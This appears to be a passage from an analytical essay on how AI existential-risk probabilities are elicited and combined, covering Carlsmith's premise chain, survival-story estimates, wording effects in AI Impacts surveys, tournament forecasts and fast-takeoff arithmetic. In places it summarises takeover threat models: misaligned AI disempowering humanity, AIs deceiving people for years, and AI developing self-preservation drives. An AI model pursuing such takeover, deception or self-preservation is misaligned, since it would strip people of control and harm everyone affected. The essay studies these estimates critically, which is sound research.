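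In replies that Soares published alongside the comments, Carlsmith argues that some claims do consist of many independent parts. His example is the prediction that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery, which is rightly judged by multiplying. He thinks an argument should be split where the separate uncertainties are, with any shared cause made a separate premise. For Trump's nomination, that premise might have been that he was a really effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggests a fast takeoff, general incompetence in society's response, or Yudkowsky being right about things in general. He sees little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives.

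Carlsmith also doubts that he left out many ways AI could take power, since nearly every such story includes his premises. But he concedes that his 40% for the fifth premise, disempowerment, may be too low, because an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to disempower everyone. He was thinking of revising that figure, which may partly explain why his overall estimate later rose above 10%, although he never gave this as a reason.

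Soares thinks a fair test would also describe survival as a chain of steps. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers approach the problem seriously and competently. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that people could survive without all three. If they had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, their overall chance would be about 46% (0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30). Treating optional steps as required can therefore overstate the risk in a chain leading to survival and understate it in a chain leading to catastrophe.

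### Long lists of ways to fail

The same reluctance to give extreme probabilities inflates the total when any one item on a list would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in ten independent ways, each with a true probability of 1%. The total risk is about 10%. Someone who thinks 1% sounds overconfident and gives each 10% will get a total of about 65%.

People rarely publish this calculation. More often, they call the case for doom "disjunctive", meaning there are many ways it could happen, and leave the listener to assume that the total probability is high. Ten ways with a probability of one in a thousand each would add up to only 1%, so a long list without probabilities doesn't show that the total is high.

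Many arguments combine a chain of steps that must all happen with a list of separate ways for doom to occur. One forum user thought four things would have to go wrong for the first project that builds AGI to cause doom, with conditional probabilities of 35%, 25%, 75% and 80%. These multiply to 5.25%. But other projects would follow, and any one of them might cause doom, so the user put the total risk at around 25%. If every project carried the same independent risk of 5.25%, six projects would bring the total above 25%, and a hundred would make doom almost certain. The user instead expected the risk to fall as developers learned from experience, and the outcomes to be highly correlated. The 25% estimate therefore depends more on those two assumptions than on the four probabilities for the first project.

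### Avoiding disaster or reaching safety

Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks its framing lowers people's estimates of the risk. The report asks how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe. Lifland would also ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Asking about safety instead of catastrophe shouldn't logically change the answer, but it affects what people imagine. People asked about catastrophe tend to picture a particular AI system and judge whether it would take over, while those asked about safety have to consider whether every developer will avoid deploying such a system. If each of 20 developers independently has a 10% chance of a failure, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will have it. Lifland thinks this may justify very high probabilities for some of Carlsmith's premises, and that people hesitate to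 give such probabilities because the numbers feel overconfident.

Carlsmith answered that the chance of a nearly ideal future depends on many things his report leaves out, such as misuse and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that this would make the project harder, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

With a fixed horizon, the two framings also do not cover every outcome, because by 2070 humanity might have neither suffered a catastrophe nor reached lasting safety. Someone who gives a 40% chance of reaching safety by then can consistently give a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance of neither. Subtracting the 40% from 100% would put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 60%, six times that person's estimate.

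### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2026), start from the ways humanity could survive. They identify four and calculate the chance that all of them fail. They use a horizon of a few thousand years, and count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. One of their examples is an "alignment fan", who has the most faith in alignment:

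| Survival story | Chance it works if those above fail | Chance it fails | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | 20% | 80% | 72% |
| Alignment: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | 40% | 60% | 21.6% |

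A pessimist who gives each story a 10% chance gets a 66% risk of destruction, a moderate optimist who gives each 50% gets 6.25%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. The paper also gives a range of roughly 24% to 81% for someone whose estimate for each story is between 5% and 25%, but the lower end should be 0.75⁴ = 32%. It says that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's risk of destruction to the optimist's. Their chances of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of about three.

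Cappelen and colleagues use the method to argue that a very low estimate takes a lot of confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still has a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must think alignment or oversight would then succeed more than 75% of the time.

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that this method tends to overestimate the risk, because there may be ways of surviving that nobody has listed. For example, many superhuman AIs might hold one another in check, even if none of them is aligned and people can't disable them. Adding a category for "all other ways of surviving" wouldn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung therefore treats the result as an upper limit, whereas a chain like Carlsmith's gives a lower limit.

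In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit in principle, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. If the friend stays away, the reason is probably on the list. The comparison is weaker for AI, because people have seen many friends miss parties but nobody has seen how a civilization survives superhuman AI. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add Dung's scenario as a fifth survival story. If it had a 20% chance of coming true after the other four failed, the alignment fan's risk would fall from 21.6% to 17.3%.

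The result is an upper limit only if the probabilities for the listed stories are right. Catastrophe requires every survival story to fail, so the stories also form a chain of steps, and Yudkowsky's first error can make the estimated risk too low. If the moderate optimist gave a fifth story 50% out of habit, their risk would halve to about 3%. Missing stories push the estimate up and middling answers push it down, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

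Dung recommends using both methods and treating any conflict as a sign that at least one estimate is wrong. Soares gives at least 77% for three premises by 2070, which is higher than the 66% that the pessimist gets for the next few thousand years. If the two definitions of catastrophe are close enough, nobody could consistently hold both estimates.

### Experiments on unpacking and categories

In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how people judge a list of possibilities instead of the whole. They asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start came from each cause on a list. One group's list had six specific causes, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition system, plus "all other problems", which received 7.8% on average. Another group's list left out three of the specific causes. Going by the first group's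 answers, "all other problems" should now have received 46.8%, but it received only 14%. People mostly gave the missing share to the causes still listed. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

Someone who estimates AI risk from a list of routes to catastrophe is likely to give too little probability to whatever the list omits. The same applies to a list of ways to survive, which supports Dung's objection to a catch-all category.

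Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Spelling out what an event includes ("unpacking" it) brings more possibilities to mind and makes it seem more likely. Unpacking the alternatives makes it seem less likely. In one experiment, students estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause:

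| Cause of death | Judged as a whole | Parts judged separately, then added |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% (heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other 33%) |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% (accident 32%, homicide 10%, other 11%) |

The unpacked totals add up to 126%. Splitting the question brought the answer for natural causes closer to the true figure of over 90%, but made the answer for unnatural causes less accurate. So the experiment doesn't show that either a headline estimate or the sum of its parts is generally more accurate.

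One possible explanation is that people took the extra detail as a hint from the researchers. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each person what share of couples have n children, where n was the last digit of that person's phone number. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, examine how people judge one possibility out of several. Support theory implies that people group the alternatives together and find the group less plausible than its members would seem in total if considered separately. A question that mentions only an AI catastrophe would then get a higher answer than one that also lists several ways for things to go well. But the size and direction of such effects vary. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation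 between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less. An analyst therefore can't correct for the wording with a standard discount.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities drift toward equal shares for whatever categories the analyst lists. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. In four related experiments, psychologists changed only the wording of a question. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities (it is or it isn't), so people start near one half. Asking for the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, so they start near one seventh. The answers leaned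 toward the starting point each wording suggested.

Suppose a person believes there is a 10% chance of AI catastrophe but moves each answer a quarter of the way toward equal shares. With two categories, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the answer for catastrophe is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20%. With one kind of catastrophe and four kinds of good outcome, it is 12.5%. With four kinds of catastrophe and one good outcome, the four catastrophes add up to 27.5%. In each case the categories cover every future and the answers add up to 100%, so a consistency check on a single list wouldn't detect this shift.

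### Four probabilities, many totals

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build their estimate from four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Given that, p₂ is the chance that AI takes over the main decisions, and p₃ is the chance that an AI which takes over is misaligned from the start. If it begins well aligned, p₄ is the chance that nothing can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. Either problem leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment:

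p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

These are some of their scenarios:

| Scenario | AI arrives | AI takes over | Misaligned at the start | Can't be corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
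| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

The arithmetic is right in every row. In "Aligned ASI Possible" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), the chance that AI arrives and takes over is 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%. Misalignment from the start accounts for 0.63 × 0.40 = 25.2%, and goals that go wrong later add 0.63 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 22.7%, for a total of 47.9%.

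Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs so that each total roughly matches a headline estimate from a well-known person or group. The inputs are illustrative and don't represent those people's views, so the match is not evidence that anyone's real estimates are consistent. With four inputs to choose and only one total to match, they could fit almost any headline estimate. The formula assumes that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over. It also leaves out accidents and misuse, and Growiec and Prettner say that including them would raise the total.

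The "Radically Agnostic" row shows how much the structure matters. Four answers of 50% give 19% here, but 6.25% for the moderate optimist with four survival stories. The first figure is higher because only one of Growiec and Prettner's last two problems has to occur, whereas all four survival stories have to fail.

Rows with similar totals can also imply very different reactions to the same news. The totals for "Machines of Loving Grace" and "Grok Will Know Better" differ by only five percentage points, but if AI did take over, the risk would rise to 65% in the first, where a takeover is unlikely but dangerous, and to only 19% in the second, where it is likely but fairly safe.

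## Do survey and tournament answers contradict one another?

Growiec and Prettner picked their inputs to match other people's headline estimates. Surveys and tournaments collect estimates directly, but the organisers seldom ask everyone every question. A group's answers can therefore contradict one another even when no individual's do. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, a narrow question about extinction drew higher answers than a broader one, but different people answered the two questions. Individual respondents did produce another mismatch in the same survey.

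### Three ways to ask about extinction

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach from six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) analyses their answers. AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

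| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control: human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year: future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The hundred-year wording is narrower than the general one and drew slightly lower answers, as it should. The loss-of-control wording is also narrower, since losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. But it drew higher answers on every measure, with a median twice as high.

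No respondent contradicted themselves here, because nobody saw both wordings. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which found the same medians of 5% and 10%, makes this point and suggests that the gap could be noise. But random assignment makes the groups comparable, and if everyone in a population rates the narrower event no higher than the broader one, the population's median and mean for the narrower event can't be higher. Medians don't multiply, which explained the superforecasters' answers in Carlsmith's study but doesn't explain this gap, so either chance produced it or the wording changed people's answers.

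The doubled median makes the gap look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a group's median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was 47% for the general wording and 51% for loss of control. Even if the wording had no effect, two random groups of these sizes would differ by four points or more roughly one time in ten. Chance is less likely to explain the difference in means. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, a gap of 3.2 points would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The loss-of-control wording probably did raise the answers, but only by a few points.

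### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In a classic 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail fits Linda's description better, and people judged the fit instead of the probability, a habit psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. AI Impacts offers this heuristic as the other possible explanation for its 2022 result.

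Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments resembles the AI survey more closely, because different people answered each version. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The earthquake group gave higher estimates, although their version covers only some of the floods in the other. An earthquake gives people a cause to picture, and losing control of AI may give them one for extinction.

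The gap could also come from how respondents read the loss-of-control question, rather than from inconsistent beliefs. Some may have taken it to mean "if people can't control advanced AI, how likely is it that this causes extinction or disempowerment?" The answer to that is a conditional probability, which can be much higher than the general figure. Someone who sees a 25% chance of losing control, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if that happens, would answer 40% on the conditional reading and 10% otherwise. If a tenth of respondents read the question conditionally and answered 30 points higher as a result, the mean would rise by three points, nearly the whole gap.

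Katja Grace, who leads the survey, combines the three wordings in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that if the typical respondent gives at least 5% for the next hundred years, or for loss of control alone, then the risk from all AI advances over all time should be at least 5% too. This is valid if respondents are consistent. But by the same reasoning, the loss-of-control median of 10% would be a minimum for the overall risk, and the people who estimated that risk directly gave a median of 5%. This reasoning can't set a reliable minimum when answers shift with the wording. The 5% figure is supported more simply by the general question, where it was the median answer.

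### Two answers from the same people

Nearly every respondent also answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told them to assume that such machines will exist, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity:

| Effect | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |
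| On balance bad | 15% | 18% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% |
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| **Sum** | **75%** | **100%** |

The medians add up to 75%, although the instructions required each person's answers to add up to 100%. This is another reason not to check a group's consistency by adding its medians.

The 9% mean for extremely bad outcomes is the more serious problem, because it is lower than all three means for the extinction questions. One would expect it to be higher, since "extremely bad" sounds broader than extinction or disempowerment, and assuming that the machines exist should make a catastrophe more likely. If one person gave 9% if the machines exist, 16.2% overall, and a 90% chance that the machines will exist, their risk if the machines never exist would have to be (16.2 − 0.90 × 9) / 0.10 = 81%. Implausibly, AI would then be nine times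 as dangerous if it never became that capable.

This time the same people answered both the question about extinction or disempowerment and the one about extremely bad outcomes. Across the three groups, about 47% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more in the version of the extinction question they saw, but only 38% did so for an extremely bad outcome. At least about 200 people must therefore have put extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more and extremely bad outcomes below 10%. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone can find the exact number.

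Some of these people may not be contradicting themselves, since a person who thinks humanity could live comfortably under the control of machines might rate disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad". Grace and colleagues take the similar answers as a hint that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians support that interpretation better than the means do.

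The format may explain much of the rest. In the experiments on categories, people's answers drifted toward equal shares, which are 20% each for five outcomes but 50% for an event that either happens or doesn't. If people believe the risk is 5% on average, and each answer moves a quarter of the way toward equal shares, the question with five outcomes would give a mean of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 8.75%, and the general extinction question 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 50 = 16.25%. The actual means were 9% and 16.2%. A single underlying belief could therefore have produced both answers, and it could be lower than either of them. The match isn't strong evidence for this, because two adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any two results.

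The survey's widest gap is between two dates for full automation. Respondents asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines could do all of them better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For respondents asked about occupations, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Again, different people answered the two questions, and only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but neither difference seems large enough to explain 69 years. Anyone who takes the first probability in a chain of estimates from this survey could start with a 50% chance of full automation by mid-century or a much lower one, depending on which question they use.

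In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers objected that the survey's funding and the framing of its questions biased the results toward alarm. Grace replies in the FAQ that the invitation didn't mention risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it doesn't settle the complaint about framing, because people who have never considered a question are the most likely to be influenced by its wording.

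### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated a range of risks to humanity. They forecast alone at first, then debated in teams and revised their answers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Karger and colleagues (2023) report that the median superforecaster put the chance by 2100 at 9% for a catastrophe of any kind and 1% for extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. For catastrophes caused by AI, the median was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among experts.

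Grace and colleagues list median probabilities of extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among 15 experts on existential risk in general. These medians are uncertain, particularly the one for AI experts, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 10%. Individual answers also varied widely, and even without the seven participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

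The tournament also had separate questions for the main causes of extinction, so its figures allow a rough check of the parts against the total:

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| **Sum of these causes** | **0.46%** | **4.55%** |
| **Stated total** | **1%** | **6%** |

Both totals exceed the sum of their parts, which the rules of probability allow, because other things could also cause extinction. But anyone who held all the superforecasters' figures would have to believe that everything else, such as asteroids, natural pandemics and dangers nobody has thought of, is more likely to wipe out humanity than AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war combined. Probably few of them believed that. Medians often add up to less than they should, as they did in the AI Impacts question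 with five outcomes. In the experts' column, the figures also come from different groups, with specialists in each field estimating the risk from that cause and experts of all kinds estimating the total.

Superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI is about 18% of their median for an AI catastrophe. For experts, the figure is 25%. Dividing medians is also only a rough guide, but these ratios suggest that the groups disagreed much more over whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than over whether such a disaster would end in extinction.

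The tournament and the AI Impacts survey don't contradict each other. The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, while the survey's researchers gave a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, so one person could hold both estimates. The tournament's superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance, and another group of superforecasters gave 1% to Carlsmith's argument, which has a deadline 30 years earlier. These two estimates are also compatible, because Carlsmith's existential catastrophes include futures in which people survive.

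### Percentages or odds

The largest mismatch in this literature comes from changing how people write their answers. Karger and colleagues showed one group of respondents examples of low probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, this group's estimates of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than estimates obtained in the usual way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

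Anyone who gave both answers about the same event would contradict themselves more than any forecaster discussed so far. The two figures differ by a factor of almost a million, while Ruth's estimate for her fast branch exceeded her headline estimate by a fifth.

People asked for a percentage tend to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Hardly anyone would think to type 0.00033%, the probability they would need to enter to rate extinction as likely as death by lightning. But the experiment introduced the odds format and the lightning example together, so the example may have lowered the answers regardless of the format, just as a one-in-five example might have raised them. The result doesn't isolate the effect of odds or establish that the lower answers are closer to what people believe.

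Grace doubts that the effect undermines the researchers' 5%. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which would be strange ways to express a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about the subject had had more time to notice such a mistake, yet their figures were similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who hadn't. Grace also knows of only one observation of the effect.

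These are good arguments against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and wrote it down badly, but they are weaker against the possibility that many had no number in mind. Someone who has never considered the question may give whatever sounds small on the scale provided, which is 5% on one scale and one in several million on the other. Neither answer would reflect an estimate they already held, and checking either against their scenario estimates would mostly test how they respond to questionnaires.

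### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future AI won't have goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

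A disagreement of this kind can produce very different headline estimates from people who agree on everything else. Two researchers might both put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if advanced AI turns out to be an agent and at 1% if it stays a tool. If one thinks an agent is 90% likely and the other thinks 10%, their headline estimates are 36% and 5%.

Everyone in Field's survey rated the same statements, so the percentages also show the minimum share of respondents who agreed with both statements in a pair. In the table of results, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both. Similarly, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% agreed with both that statement and the one about researchers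 being concerned. Neither pair is strictly contradictory. A risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, and AI could cause a catastrophe before it meets Field's standard for AGI, which is to be better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. But a reader who saw only one of these percentages could easily misjudge how worried the group was.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. One concept in the survey was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different aims will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it. That figure is too low if the table is right, because the table shows that 63% had never heard of the concept or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about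 it. The link between knowledge and concern is plausible whichever figure is right, but it doesn't establish that learning about safety makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

### Surveys from 2026

The AI Impacts answers are now three years old, and newer surveys are hard to compare with them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that put the general wording to the audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey added the assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" and offered seven ranges instead of a blank space. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event,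 the median response rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

Kestin and Soares warn against comparing the audience's answers directly with the researchers' 5%, because the audience had chosen to attend, the question had an extra condition, and AI had advanced in the meantime. The answer format is especially suspect because four of the seven ranges lie at or above 40%. If everyone had picked a range at random, 57% would have chosen one of those four, and the average of the midpoints would have been 50%. The audience's actual figures before the talk were 57% and 50.5%. The audience may well have held real and sharply divided opinions, but these totals can't distinguish such opinions from guesses.

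The rise in the median also overstates how much people changed their minds. The median rose by 20 points because it moved from one answer range to the next, and the midpoints of those ranges are 20 points apart. The mean rose by only six points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Those who raised their estimates weren't inconsistent, since they had heard new arguments in between.

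Press reports confuse the numbers further. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) describes a study whose respondents saw a 20% chance that AI would do something catastrophic within five years, such as causing a million deaths. Its headline makes a different claim, that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. If every respondent gave a 20% chance, all of them would think a catastrophe possible. The average would also be 20% if one in five thought it certain and the rest thought it impossible. The 20% estimate is also compatible with a 5% risk of extinction, because a million deaths is only about one person in 8,000.

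Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the respondents to the most recent survey of AI researchers, which concerns policy, favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests widespread unease, but it can't be converted into a probability. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might think that high enough to justify slowing down, while someone who puts it at 30% might oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

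### What counts as disempowerment

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. This group is far more worried than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, even though the 2023 question had no deadline. However, its members work on these risks professionally.

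The respondents' comments show that they weren't all estimating the same event. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if humans in their present form no longer existed. Another took disempowerment to mean that humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shared many of those values. A third put the probability of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not be bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their lives today.

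These readings can change a headline estimate substantially. A forecaster might see an 8% chance that humanity dies out and nothing it valued survives, a 5% chance that AI successors replace humanity and carry on its values, and a 12% chance that people survive but permanently lose control to AI with other aims. Read literally, the summit question covers all three outcomes, so the answer is 25%. The more lenient readings exclude the 5% and give 20%, even though the question explicitly includes extinction and no humans would remain in that outcome.

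The question also doesn't mention AI, so the 25% is an estimate of existential risk from every source, and AI's share of it could be smaller. One respondent attributed most of their probability of extinction to the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. A critic would have to ask which futures a respondent had counted before comparing their answer with their estimate for an AI takeover.

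## Do estimates of a fast takeoff fit the estimates of catastrophe?

Almost every published pair of estimates is consistent, mainly because the two figures constrain each other so little. Forecasters who publish both a probability of a fast takeoff and a headline estimate of catastrophe rarely publish the risk of catastrophe if the takeoff is fast, which would connect the two. Without it, the ceiling rule gives only an upper limit, which can be anywhere from 10% to 95% with typical survey answers. The few conditional estimates that exist range from about 10% to 75%, but they refer to different kinds of speed and catastrophe.

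### Why speed might change the risk

The usual argument for linking a fast takeoff to catastrophe is that if people hadn't already solved the problem of controlling AI, they would have very little time to do so. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, describes a slow takeoff as one that takes years and a fast one as a jump that takes months or even minutes. The paper adds that a fast takeoff may be impossible, because self-improvement could run into diminishing returns.

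A faster takeoff could also give one company or country a larger lead. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival. If progress is steady, six months is 5% of a ten-year takeoff but a third of an 18-month one. Whoever is ahead in the faster case, whether a government or a misaligned AI, has a much better chance of gaining an irreversible advantage.

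The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is among those who think speed is dangerous. In July 2026 it proposed slowing AI research to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.

Some people think nearly all the danger lies in a fast takeoff. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, told Carlsmith that his scenarios for doom depend on either "foom", a sudden jump in abilities, or many AI systems deceiving people in the same way for years. Without one of these, he argued, a misaligned system would emerge in a world full of other capable AIs, whose owners would use them against it. Governments could also cut off its supply of chips or destroy its data centres.

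Carlsmith replied that his argument needs neither a sudden jump nor a single dominant AI. Chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans as a whole, even though no one human has taken over the world and people constantly compete with one another. He imagines powerful AIs that each try to maximize clicks on a different website. They might keep one another in check while people lost any ability to compete with them. He still finds slower takeoffs somewhat reassuring, because he expects people and moderately powerful AIs to bargain and trade during them.

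Aschenbrenner's estimates are consistent only if he considers a sudden jump very unlikely. He wrote that if somebody in a garage could suddenly build an advanced system in a world like today's, "we are doomed". Yet his headline estimate for Carlsmith's argument was about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. If "doomed" means near-certain catastrophe, he can give such a jump at most about a 0.5% chance by 2070, or 2% if the relevant AI systems are feasible by then, which he thought 25% likely. He published no probability for the jump, but he asked for more research into how likely it is and said the results could substantially change his estimate.

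In Gan's model, a slow takeoff could be more dangerous than a fast one, because dangerous systems are in use for longer while the danger of each advance stays the same. Suppose the advances carry a total hazard of 0.3 however long they take, and having the systems in use adds 0.01 a month. An 18-month takeoff then has a 38% risk of catastrophe, and a five-year takeoff has a 59% risk. A slower takeoff is safer only if people use the extra time well. If safety research cut the total hazard of the five-year takeoff by three quarters, the risk would fall to 20%.

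AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. These answers don't directly measure beliefs about risk, since someone might want faster progress to get new medicines. Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the argument about leads.

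### What the researchers' answers allow

AI Impacts asked the researchers three questions about an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. All three assume that high-level machine intelligence already exists. So does the question about long-run effects, on which the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%. The ceiling rule therefore gives the highest risk that each definition of "fast" allows:

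| Definition of a fast takeoff | Median probability | Highest possible risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years | about 50% | about 10% |
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically within two years | 20% | 25% |
| AI becomes vastly better than people at all professions within two years | 10% | 50% |

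The lowest possible risk is zero in every row, because none of the definitions has to overlap with the 5%. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is more dangerous than average must put its risk above 5%. The range is then 5–10% on the first definition and 5–50% on the third, so the choice of definition affects the answer far more than respondents' beliefs about danger. The first row is also the loosest match, because AI Impacts asked how likely the argument for a feedback loop was to be "broadly correct", and the median answer was the 41–60% band.

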